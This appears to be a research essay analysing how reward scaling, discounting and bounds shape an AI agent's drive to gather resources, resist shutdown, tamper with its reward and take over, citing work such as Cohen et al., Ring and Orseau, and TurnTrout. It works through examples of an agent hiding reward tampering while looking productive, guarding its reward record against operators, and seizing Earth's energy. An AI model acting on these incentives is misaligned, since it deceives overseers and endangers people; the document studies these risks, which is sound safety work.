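Whether an agent wants more memory depends on how its present reward function scores a wider record. Three agents have 8-bit records, all full, and someone offers to widen each record to 16 bits, which the agent can then fill:

| What the agent values | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of this 8-bit record | 255 | 255 | None |
| The integer stored here, however wide | 255 | 65,535 | 65,280 |
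| The stored number as a share of the maximum | 255/255 = 1 | 65,535/65,535 = 1 | None |

The first agent ignores the new bits, and would turn down the offer if accepting meant giving up any reward. The second agent wants the bits, and would then want another eight. Multiplying its rewards by any positive number, or adding any constant to them, would not change how much it wants the bits.

The third agent is much worse off at first, because its share falls from 100% to 0.4% and returns to 100% only when it fills the record. It can even gain by giving up memory. If its 8-bit record holds a 3, cutting the record to two bits would raise its share from 1.2% to 100% without changing the number.

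The third agent's reward is not a rescaled version of the second's, because its divisor depends on the outcome that the agent is evaluating. The divisor is 255 for one record and 65,535 for the other. Dividing every reward by 255 would be a positive affine transformation, which does not change an agent's preferences. Describing a reward as "normalised to between 0 and 1" therefore doesn't settle whether the agent wants a planet of memory, which depends on whether the divisor stays the same when the record grows.

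So the objection doesn't defeat the memory argument, but anyone who makes the argument has to specify an agent like the second one. The first and third agents have no reason to acquire hardware to store a larger number, though they might still use it for other purposes, such as protecting their records.

### When the agent can end its task

The derivation assumed that the task never ends. In many tasks, the agent's choices affect when the task ends, so adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which choice is best.

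Without discounting, an agent that can either finish in one step for a total reward of 10 or take five steps for a total of 8 should finish in one step. If the reward at every step rises by 1, the constant is added once on the short route and five times on the long one. The totals become 11 and 13, so the agent should take the long route. Any constant above 0.5 reverses the choice. With a discount factor γ, adding a constant b to the reward at every step increases the return from a task of T steps by b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T.

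This example is consistent with the principle that only differences matter, because the constant changes the difference between carrying on and having finished. An agent that has finished no longer receives the constant. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* explains that the original ranking would return if a finished agent went on receiving it for ever. Multiplying the rewards does not cause this problem, because a finished agent's reward of 0 stays 0, so an agent scored up to 10^100 is no keener in a short task than in an endless one.

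Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which behaviour is best, just as adding one can. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid in which an agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, so the shortest route is best. Subtracting the average reward of −1 turns every reward into 0, which makes all routes equally good.

Potential-based shaping has the same problem. When an episode (one attempt at a task) ends after n steps, a term γ^n Φ(s_n) remains that depends on the agent's final state, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. The agent with a potential of 10 for each computer could buy one on the last step, collect the bonus of 9, and avoid the later penalties for owning it. A bonus that was harmless in an endless task would then encourage the agent to acquire computers just before the episode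 ends.

The effect shows up in trained agents. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents that learn by imitating an expert and get their reward from a second network that scores the imitation. When that reward was always positive, the agents failed every task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. When it was always negative, agents that had several ways to end an episode often ended it without completing the task. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walker did best with a bonus of 1 for each step on which it hadn't fallen. Without the bonus, it had trouble discovering how to walk. When the bonus was too large, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of its reward.

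A reward function learned from people's judgements can pick up such a constant by accident. In a common method, people compare two equally long clips of behaviour, and training fits the reward function to their choices. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to both clips, so the comparisons don't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when tasks vary in length, this arbitrary constant can decide whether the agent has an incentive to finish.

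Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. One agent maximised the total of the learned scores over time. Another took the action with the highest score at each step, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total, since an agent that can keep raising its total by going round a loop has no reason to finish the task. They recommend treating a finished task as an endless series of steps with a reward of 0 and including those steps in the comparisons. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

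### Survival and shutdown

Shutdown is one way for a task to end, so adding a constant to the reward at each step can determine whether an agent gets a higher return by staying on. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it is running and 0 once it is off. Its discount factor γ is 0.99, and its operators have a 1% chance of switching it off at each step. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If extra hardware would cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1% per step, the expected return would rise to about 91, so the agent has a strong reason to get the hardware.

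If the designers subtract 2 from the reward for each running step, the two returns become −50 and −91, and the agent does better to leave the hardware alone and help the operators find the switch. If they subtract 1 instead, both returns are 0 and neither option is better for the agent.

These results depend on the reward for being off staying at 0. If it also fell by 2, running would still earn 1 more per step than being off, and the agent would have as much incentive to acquire the hardware as before. In the earlier hallway example, the off state had its own reward at every step, so adding a constant to the reward of every state would have made no difference. An agent's incentive to avoid or seek shutdown depends on how its reward while running compares with its reward for being off, which is usually 0 if the designer never considered it.

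Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. The probabilities that AIXI's model assigns to its possible next observations can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They show that an agent that maximises value treats this chance of death exactly like an equal chance of entering a state where its reward is always 0, although nothing in its program assigns death a reward of 0.

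The consequence is easiest to see in a variant of the agent that knows its environment. If its rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent avoids certain death. Shifting the range to between −1 and 0 makes death the best possible outcome, and the agent seeks it.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that prefers to be off would shut itself down once it was able to, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They acknowledge that a death-seeking agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to shut down is hard. The tripwire could also fail through wireheading. If the reward record can hold positive numbers, a capable agent could write one there and would then prefer to stay on.

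### Baselines and centring in training

The results so far concern the best policy, which an agent might take a very long time to learn. The size of the rewards can matter a great deal during learning, even when it doesn't affect which policy is best.

Consider a learner that picks A or B with equal probability. One standard method multiplies the reward by a number that shows how to make the chosen action more likely. Here that number is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, where positive updates favour A. The table shows the updates when A earns 1 more than B:

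| Rewards for A and B | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 101 and 100 | +50.5 | −50 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average change is the same in every row, because probabilities must add up to 1, so making every action more likely cancels out. But in the second row, each try makes the learner much more likely to repeat whatever it just did, and it needs a great many tries to learn from the small difference in reward. Training methods therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 turns the first row into the third, where every try moves the learner in the right direction by the same amount.

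Reward centring does something similar for tasks that never end by subtracting a running average of the rewards from each reward. Naik and colleagues illustrate the need for it with three states, A, B and C, that the agent visits in a cycle, earning 3 on leaving A and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 1 per step, so with γ at 0.99, every state's value includes a constant 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Centring changes the values from 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the learner no longer has to estimate a large number accurately to detect a small difference.

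Naik and colleagues also trained an agent to accept or reject jobs of differing priority for a set of servers. They made five versions of the problem by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which doesn't change the best policy. The agent learned at noticeably different rates across the versions without centring, but its results were similar with it. At a γ of 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centring and 0.5 with it. The agent with the larger values wasn't more strongly motivated, and it performed worse.

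Wiewiora (2011) helps to explain why a shift has this effect by proving that, for several learning methods, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, so adding 1 when γ is 0.99 is like lowering every starting estimate by 100. Whatever the learner tries first then looks much better than the untried options, and the learner may be slow to try anything else. Subtracting 1 makes the untried options look better, which encourages exploration.

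Forum users disagree about how much this matters to a learner that can't try everything. One argues that positive and negative motivation don't differ fundamentally, because a learner drawn to every option, but to one more than the rest, will end up choosing that one more often. This commenter accepts that an unsuitable zero point makes the updates noisier and learning slower. A sceptic replies that such results barely apply to agents with realistic limits on computation. When a learner experiences only a tiny part of its world and has to generalise to the rest, shifting the rewards might stop it from learning at all. The first commenter answers that people's zero point seems to move with their mood, and that this slows their learning only a little.

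The experiments by Naik and colleagues fit parts of both positions. Shifting every reward by −2 in a game of catching falling fruit substantially changed how well uncentred learners did, so shifts can matter in practice. But the experiments use small problems in which the agent meets the same situations repeatedly, so they don't test the sceptic's claim about generalising to new situations.

### Rewards for language models

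Developers of language models mostly train on differences too. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 reasoning model, the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets a reward. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the number that determines how strongly training reinforces answer i:

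A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), three of five answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0. Subtracting the mean (0.6) from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.49) gives +0.82 for the correct answers and −1.22 for the wrong ones. A positive result makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The results would be the same if a correct answer earned 10^100 instead of 1, or if a constant were added to all five rewards.

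GRPO goes further than the theorem because it uses a different a and b for each question. If a correct answer earns 1 on one question and 1,000 on another, the difference in stakes disappears. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes an alternative, RLOO++, that preserves the relative stakes by comparing each answer with the average of the others in its group and then normalising once across the whole batch of questions. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its updates therefore grow with the rewards, although Wei and colleagues note that popular optimisers, the programs that apply the updates, largely cancel out their overall size. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, for a single task and a large group, GRPO's update is the ordinary one multiplied by a positive factor, so the choice of method hardly matters in that case.

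These formulas limit what a model could gain in training by tampering with its reward. If one answer in five has a forged reward and the other four earn 0, that answer gets +2 and the others get −0.5, whether the forged number is 1 or 10^100. If all five have the same forged reward, there is no spread within the group. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the formula then gives 0/0, and in practice the group contributes no update.

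A very large forged reward can still do harm in a mixed group. Suppose one answer forges a reward of 10^100, while three of the other four honestly earn 1 and the last earns 0. After normalisation, all four get almost exactly −0.5, so training discourages the correct answers as much as the wrong one. The invariance theorem doesn't cover this case because forging changes only one reward in the group.

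Some developers are returning to an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network called a critic predicts the reward and training uses the difference between the actual reward and that prediction. Wei and colleagues found in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, that PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches and that GRPO tended to catch up as batches grew. With either method, a constant added to the final score of every answer largely cancels out, but a constant added for every word would not, because longer answers would receive more of it.

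Training on differences doesn't determine which of the three agents with 8-bit records would result. While the record's width stays fixed, "the value of this record", "the integer stored here" and "the share of the maximum" differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all answers the same way and produce identical updates under GRPO. A system that had learned one of these goals would behave the same as a system that had learned either of the others until it had a chance to widen the record.

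## What an agent would want once its reward is at the maximum

An agent that values the number in one particular 8-bit record can't increase it once every bit is 1. The same is true of any agent with a bounded reward that can write the top value itself. Suppose an agent's reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent has gained access to its own memory and written a 1. More memory would not raise its reward, so the argument that it would want a planet's worth of memory doesn't apply. But people disagree about whether the agent would stop wanting anything.

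### Wireheading as a safety valve

*Artificial intelligence wireheading* suggests that it would, and predicts that this will be the most common way for attempts at very advanced AI to fail.

Another forum post argues that this is a source of safety. It builds on Joscha Bach's remark, known as the Lebowski theorem, that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. A system that learns to tamper with its reward early in its development has no need to become more intelligent, so hackable rewards would be a mild safeguard. The post warns, with moderate confidence, that research on preventing reward tampering removes this safeguard, so moderate progress in AI safety could be more dangerous than very little.

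Even if the valve works, it probably won't stay open for long. One commenter pointed out that developers want systems that do useful work, so they will secure any channel that a system exploits, whether or not safety researchers help them. Another expected that somebody would try again within weeks if the first superintelligent system destroyed itself.

### Why the agent might defend its record

A more basic objection is that the agent might not become inert. Its operators could switch it off or restore the old reward, and a commenter argued that the agent could be sure of preventing this only by taking over the universe and leaving no other agents in it except ones that share its aims.

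The operators are a serious threat to an agent that has tampered with its reward, because they have a reason to intervene if it stops working. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each year that its reward record survives, and doesn't discount future rewards. If it stops working, there is a 90% chance each year that someone switches it off, and its expected total is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it keeps working and hides the tampering, the yearly risk might be only 1%, which gives an expected total of 100. The easiest way for the agent to protect itself could therefore be to keep doing its job, at least until it had more reliable protection, and the operators wouldn't notice the tampering.

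Even an agent that destroys itself could leave a danger behind. One commenter, offering this only as an intuition, imagined an AI that wants as much current as possible in one of its own wires. Before burning itself out, it writes a second AI on another computer to pursue the same goal. The second AI retrieves the ruined circuit boards from the bin and uses everything it can get to protect and power them.

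### Changing the forecast instead

The counter-reply is that the agent has a much easier option than conquest. If it can edit its own reward, it can also edit its own expectations, so that it predicts a 100% chance of survival whatever happens.

Whether the agent would edit its forecast depends on which forecast it uses to decide. Suppose its present forecast gives an expected total reward of 1,000 if it builds defences and 100 if it leaves the record unguarded. Editing the forecast would make a later version of the agent more confident, but the record would still be unguarded, so the present forecast still puts that plan at 100. An agent that decides by its present forecast would therefore build the defences. An agent would choose the edit only if it scored plans by what its later self would *believe*, and commenters noted that it is easy to avoid building such an agent.

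A second kind of edit, which makes the reward constant, is harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot's reward is the number of blue pixels its camera sees. If it holds a blue screen in front of the camera, it has a reason to stop people from taking the screen away. A commenter argued that if the robot instead rewrites its reward program to return the same large number in every situation, it no longer has any reason to care about the rest of the world.

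That is right if the robot uses the rewritten program to score every future it considers, including those in which it is off, because all its plans then get the same score. But if it counts a reward of 0 for each step after a shutdown, staying on still scores higher, and the robot has as much reason to protect itself as before. A later forum post that proposed wireheading as a way to contain AI had the same problem. Its author concluded that the method requires a system that can't represent its own future, and conceded that a system stuck in a high-reward loop on existing hardware would still have something valuable to protect.

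### Being more certain of the maximum

If the reward at each step is either 0 or 1, the expected return is

p_0 + γ p_1 + γ² p_2 + … = Σ γ^t p_t

where p_t is the probability that the reward is 1 at step t. The agent can't raise the reward above 1, but it can raise these probabilities. Resources might help it to become more certain that it has the maximum now, or to keep the maximum for longer.

Bostrom illustrates the first possibility with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and to correct any mistake.

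Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has made a mistake, and each independent test would reveal the mistake nine times out of ten. The first test raises its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the tenth by less than one in a trillion. An expected-utility maximiser with no better option should still run the tenth test, and acquire whatever it needs to run it. This holds under Bostrom's condition that the resources have no relevant downside for the agent. If each test carried a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the paperclips, the agent would stop after three.

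*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, discusses the same problem using the example of ten paperclips. One participant suggested telling the agent how certain it needs to be, for example between 89% and 95%. This would end the checking, because an agent that gets full marks for being 95% sure gains nothing from being 96% sure. But it also makes the agent's confidence part of its goal. The agent could now succeed by editing its expectations, which didn't help the agent that wanted its record to survive.

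An agent that has written a 1 to its reward record can have similar doubts. It may have written to a backup copy, or to a decoy that its designers planted. But it can probably find out with a few tests, so the desire for certainty alone is a weak reason to acquire a planet's resources. Keeping its reward at the maximum for longer can be a much stronger reason.

### Keeping the maximum for longer

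Suppose again that the agent gets a reward of 1 per year, and let h be the chance each year that it permanently loses the reward. It gets the first year's reward for certain, the second year's with probability 1 − h, and so on. Without discounting, its expected total is

1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h

If better defences cut h from 1% to 0.1%, the total rises from 100 to 1,000, and another tenfold cut would raise it to 10,000. The yearly reward never exceeds 1, but the total has no upper limit, so capping the reward at each step doesn't limit how much the agent can gain from protection. The agent would go without reward for up to 229 years to cut h from 1% to 0.1%, even with a 1% chance of losing everything in each of those years.

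With a discount factor, the expected return is

1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

If γ is 0.9 per year, cutting the yearly risk h from 1% to 0.1% raises the return only from about 9.2 to 9.9, and eliminating the risk would raise it only to 10. The agent would give up at most about 0.7 of one year's reward to cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. This cut matters little because a γ of 0.9 has the same effect on the agent's plans as an extra 10% yearly risk that no defence can reduce.

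The length of a time step also matters. If γ is 0.99 per *second*, a perfectly safe future at maximum reward is worth 100 seconds of reward, and a 1% yearly risk is negligible. Such an agent would not start building a fortress that took a year to finish.

### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that have complete control over their own senses. The agents are modelled on AIXI, and the reward-maximising agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Everything an agent observes first passes through a "delusion box", a program that the agent can rewrite at every step.

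The reward-maximising agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 if it is fairly confident that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn 1 if there were no box. The agent uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

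At this stage the agent can't die, so it has nothing to lose by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau then store its code in the environment, which can overwrite it. In the case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always gets a reward of 0. The original agent gets 1 at every step, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is intact. They compare this agent with a survival agent, which only tries to preserve its original code. The two have the same utility at every step, so the same behaviour is best for both.

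Ring and Orseau's result suggests that a wireheaded agent would not be helpless. They compare using the delusion box to taking drugs, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information, because the box can change the reward and leave its other inputs alone. The paper also describes an agent whose goal is defined by what it observes and another that tries to predict its own observations. To delude themselves, these two have to replace their view of the world with a false one, which makes it harder for them to notice threats.

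Ring and Orseau argue from a special case and compare agents that already know their environment, though they expect learning agents to behave similarly. They also don't show that survival requires many resources. In one of their examples, a survival agent comes to suspect that a certain action would delete its code for one step, so it never tries the action again and never finds out whether the action has become harmless. They suggest that the agent with a goal might stay safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Of these, eliminating threats is the most likely to require a planet's worth of hardware.

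An agent that values the state of the world has no use for a delusion box, which changes only what the agent observes. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends designing agents this way, by defining utility over the agent's model of its environment. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard notes that a bad model leads to much simpler disasters than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

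### A camera, a box and a piece of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent might come to aim at the reward signal even if its designers meant the signal only as information about something else. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument for general readers.

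In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. Every reward so far has matched both numbers, so the agent has two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. To test them, it can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows, say, 0.4. It then gets a reward of 1, which rules out the first hypothesis. No observation could have ruled out the second, because the camera delivers the reward.

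From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in the camera's view forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth and use it to build a fortress around the camera. If the agent won, people would have no energy left to survive on.

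The catastrophe in this example depends on the agent planning far ahead and on extra energy always being worth having. It doesn't depend on the agent wanting a larger reward, since the reward can't exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions. Each could fail for some designs, and Cohen has discussed most of these exceptions:

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
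|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | The agent may not aim at reward, and so may not use such hypotheses to pursue it |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | A very pessimistic agent, or one that must stay close to human behaviour, might not experiment |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards may find it far simpler to assume that reward comes from winning |
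| Testing the two hypotheses is possible and costs little | To an agent with a short horizon, a single step is a large cost; one that no longer learns can't use the result |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | Sealing the agent and its operator in a room might provide such an argument |
| It can beat a weaker agent in any contest it is possible to win | AI systems might never get that far ahead of people |

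The first assumption has attracted the most debate. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, TurnTrout considers an AI that learns to put away trash because a person presses a reward button when it does. The AI works out that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button more and to care less about trash. Since it cares about trash now, it leaves the button alone. TurnTrout concludes that wireheading was never a likely problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning, unless there is some specific reason why training would make reward their main motive. (The essay mainly concerns training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning over a model of the world.)

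Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what raises the score and then do it. Cohen argues that an agent that had learned this strategy would find it effective elsewhere too. A commenter objected that understanding where reward comes from is different from wanting it. A monk can predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. Taking the drug would turn the monk towards chemical rewards and away from things the monk values now, such as seeing other people smile.

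The commenter's distinction seems right. The video games show that a capable agent needs to be able to model its reward, but the agent could treat the score as evidence about the task and still prefer the task if a higher score stopped meaning that the task was done better. TurnTrout accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would kill everyone and then wirehead for ever, but doesn't expect training to produce anything like AIXI. So the dispute is mostly about how often agents that value reward will exist, and much less about what they would do.

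An agent that doesn't value reward, such as the trash-collecting AI, might secure the button anyway. In a footnote to TurnTrout's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse.

### Binary rewards

One forum post proposes an agent that cares only about rewards of exactly 0 or 1 and treats any other number as 0. The designers would have to build this rule into the way the agent makes decisions, because an agent that could tamper with its reward could also tamper with a rule stored alongside it. A forged reward of 10^100 would then be worthless to the agent, which would take over its reward function only if

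P(reward is 1 | takeover) > P(reward is 1 | no takeover)

The idea is to make takeover risky and honest work safe. However, the rule limits the punishment designers can threaten, because the reward can't go below 0. If honest work earns a 1 with probability 95%, perhaps because overseers sometimes make false accusations, the agent would prefer a takeover with a 96% chance of success.

To protect honest agents, the post suggests that overseers who think they have detected a takeover roll a die and punish the agent only on a six. Suppose they wrongly accuse an honest agent 6% of the time and catch a real takeover 90% of the time. The die reduces the chance of a wrongful punishment from 6% to 1%, but it reduces the chance of a deserved one from 90% to 15%. Honest work then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 94%, and takeover succeeds 85% of the time instead of 10%. The agent still does better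 to be honest, but its advantage shrinks from 84 percentage points to 14.

The post argues that the scheme would probably be unsafe. A superintelligent agent might complete a takeover in a few milliseconds, before anyone could react, and could probably fool an automatic detector. Encrypting the agent's computations might confine it, but would also hide them from the overseers.

A binary reward, like any fixed maximum, removes the incentive to store a larger number. It doesn't change the probabilities p_t, so an agent that receives a 0 or 1 every year forever has as much reason to protect its record as before. Limiting how often the agent receives a reward would help more. An agent that receives a single 0 or 1 on a fixed date, and values nothing afterwards, has no reason to protect its record beyond that date.

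### When the agent would want little

An agent that values only its reward has no other use for energy or matter, so using them up costs it nothing in itself. Acquiring them can still cost it reward, either through delay or because the attempt might fail. Suppose a takeover fails with probability q, in which case the agent loses all future reward. If it succeeds, the yearly risk to the record falls at once to a tenth of its former level. The agent should attempt the takeover if (1 − q) times its return at the lower risk is more than its return at the present risk. These are the largest values of q it would accept:

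| Discount factor per year | Risk falls from 1% to 0.1% | Risk falls from 0.1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 82% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 45% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 0.8% |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a record that is already fairly safe, the agent would need to be more than 99% sure of success, so it would leave people alone unless it was far more powerful than they were. Without discounting, a safer record wouldn't make the agent any more cautious. It would accept a 90% chance of failure for each tenfold reduction in risk, however small the risk had become.

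Other values could also restrain the agent. Thorstad calls it "rapid swamping" when an agent values a goal so strongly that achievable progress on it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a yearly risk of 1%, perfect protection would add only about 0.8 to the agent's return. If the agent also cared about people enough to count their disempowerment as a loss of 1, it would not disempower them to protect its record. Without discounting, a large enough reduction in risk could outweigh any finite loss.

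An agent whose reward is at the maximum therefore wants little if its horizon is short compared with the time it takes to build defences, or if it discounts future reward and the remaining threats are small. It also wants little if more resources wouldn't reduce those threats, or if trying to get more resources would probably provoke a worse threat. A patient agent wants much more if its operators might switch it off and it could overpower them at little risk to itself.

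## When more resources are not worth the cost

Even an agent that always prefers more resources to fewer has to give up part of what it holds now to get them, wait for the return, and accept that it may lose what it invested. Some agents would stop once this required even a small sacrifice or risk, while others would continue at nearly any odds. The agent that values the number in its record is an extreme case of the second kind.

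Maintaining a resource can use up more than the resource provides. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Once it stops moving, it has less use for complex information processing. He adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own.

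### Discounting a growing territory

Suppose an agent sends out self-copying probes that travel at a fixed speed. After t years they have reached everything within a sphere whose radius is proportional to t. If matter has the same density everywhere, the agent's territory is proportional to t³. (Real matter is clumpy. Bostrom expects growth to come in bursts as probes reach nearby stars, and to slow down while they fill the flat disc of the Milky Way.)

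Say the agent values territory linearly and discounts at 1% a year, so that γ is 0.99. The present value of holding the territory of year t is then proportional to

t³ × 0.99^t

The present value of the territory peaks at t = 3/(−ln 0.99), or about 298 years. By year 1,000 the territory is 37 times as large as in year 300, but its present value is only about a thirtieth as much. An agent that could collect a reward for its territory only once would therefore do so near year 300. If it instead gets a reward every year in proportion to its territory, about half of its discounted total comes from the first 365 years and 99% from the first 1,000.

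The agent would not necessarily stop expanding at either date. Bostrom's point that discounting shrinks future costs along with future gains covers exactly this case, in which resources grow polynomially and the discount is exponential. Suppose a probe uses up 1 unit of matter and secures 1,000 units T years later. Seen from today, a launch in year t costs γ^t and gains 1,000 × γ^(t+T). The factor γ^t cancels, so the launch is worthwhile if

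1,000 × γ^T > 1

With γ at 0.99, a trip is worthwhile only if it takes less than 687 years, whether the launch is this year or 100 million years from now. Probes at the edge of the territory can build new ones from local matter, so later trips need not be longer than early ones. An agent that found the first launch worthwhile would probably keep launching probes.

Discounting has more effect on what the agent would sacrifice now for its distant future. The agent that gets a reward every year would trade all its territory after year 1,000 for about 1% more before then. A steep enough discount can also stop an agent from launching its first probe. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per year, the probe has to bring a gain within about 66 years. If γ is 0.99 per second, the limit is 11 minutes, which rules out mining even the Moon.

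Designers might try to make an AI too impatient to acquire resources. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a 2011 conference talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggests an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, because escaping would take several seconds (transcript in MIRI, 2014). Salamon warns that the AI might hack the clock that measures delays. If the designers gave it a more robust notion of time, it might devote itself to inventing a time machine to return to the moments it values most.

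### A reward that outgrows the discount

Discounting works differently on an agent whose reward is the largest number its memory can hold. If its memory grows with its territory, it has ct³ bits after t years, where c depends on how fast the probes travel and how much memory they can make from what they find. The present value of a full record is then about

2^(ct³) × γ^t = 2^(ct³ − kt)

where k is log₂(1/γ), or about 0.0145 when γ is 0.99. However small c is, ct³ eventually overtakes kt and keeps pulling away for as long as expansion lasts.

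Take an absurdly slow expansion, with c at one millionth, so that the agent has a single bit of memory after a century. The table compares an agent that values the number of bits with one that values the number they can hold, both discounting at 1% a year:

| Year | Bits of memory | Present value if the agent values bits | Present value if it values the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
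| 300 | 27 | 1.3 | 6.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 4.6 × 10^296 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.00001 | 3.2 × 10^2,399 |

If expansion never ended, the second agent would have no best time to fill its record, since waiting another year would always be better. If it got a reward every year, its return would be infinite and its plans would have no definite expected value. Expansion probably has to end for physical reasons, which would remove both problems. The agent would then have a reason to keep adding memory until expansion ended, at almost any discount rate.

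### Diminishing returns and the risk of losing everything

Many agents would value the tenth unit of a resource less than the first. For example, if an agent's utility for holding r units is r/(r + 1), its utility is 0.5 with 1 unit, 0.9 with 9 and 0.99 with 99, and it never reaches 1.

Suppose this agent holds 9 units and can bid for the whole universe, but will lose everything if the bid fails. Success is worth at most 1, and its 9 units are already worth 0.9. If the chance of failure is q, the bid is worth at most 1 − q, so the agent refuses whenever q is above 10%. With 99 units, it would refuse if q were above 1%. A linear agent with 9 units would bid for 9 million units even if the chance of failure were 999,998 in a million.

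Diminishing returns make the agent cautious, but it still wants more resources. A tenth unit would raise its utility from 0.9 to about 0.909, and it would take that unit if it could do so safely and without giving anything up. It would also take risks if it had little to lose. If a failed attempt to take the universe lost it only 1 of its 9 units, it would accept any chance of success above 10%. The people whose resources it wants are therefore safer if they can detect a failed attempt and make the agent lose most of what it has.

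In the abstract of the 2011 talk *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argues that nearly all agents would have utilities of this shape and so be averse to risking resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. He therefore treats risk aversion as a result that very different goals converge on, as Omohundro treats resource acquisition.

Salamon's talk considers AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If a trillionth of the universe is enough for n copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, it prefers the 10% chance. If n is vastly larger, the AI might stake everything on strange physics, such as a one-in-10^20 chance of a wormhole that leads to room for 10^200 copies. Ten times as much matter wouldn't make such a discovery ten times as likely, so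 Salamon thinks this AI could also be fairly risk-averse about resources.

The argument is convincing for goals with a low ceiling, but for goals with a very high ceiling it depends on the AI taking wormholes seriously and on physics experiments having diminishing returns. Salamon doesn't try to establish either. An AI that considered exotic physics impossible and wanted as many copies as possible would value resources linearly.

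The agent that values the number in its record falls within Shulman's exceptions, because each extra bit of memory is worth more to it than the last. It would give up a guaranteed half of a planet's memory for almost any chance of getting all of it.

### Trade and seizure

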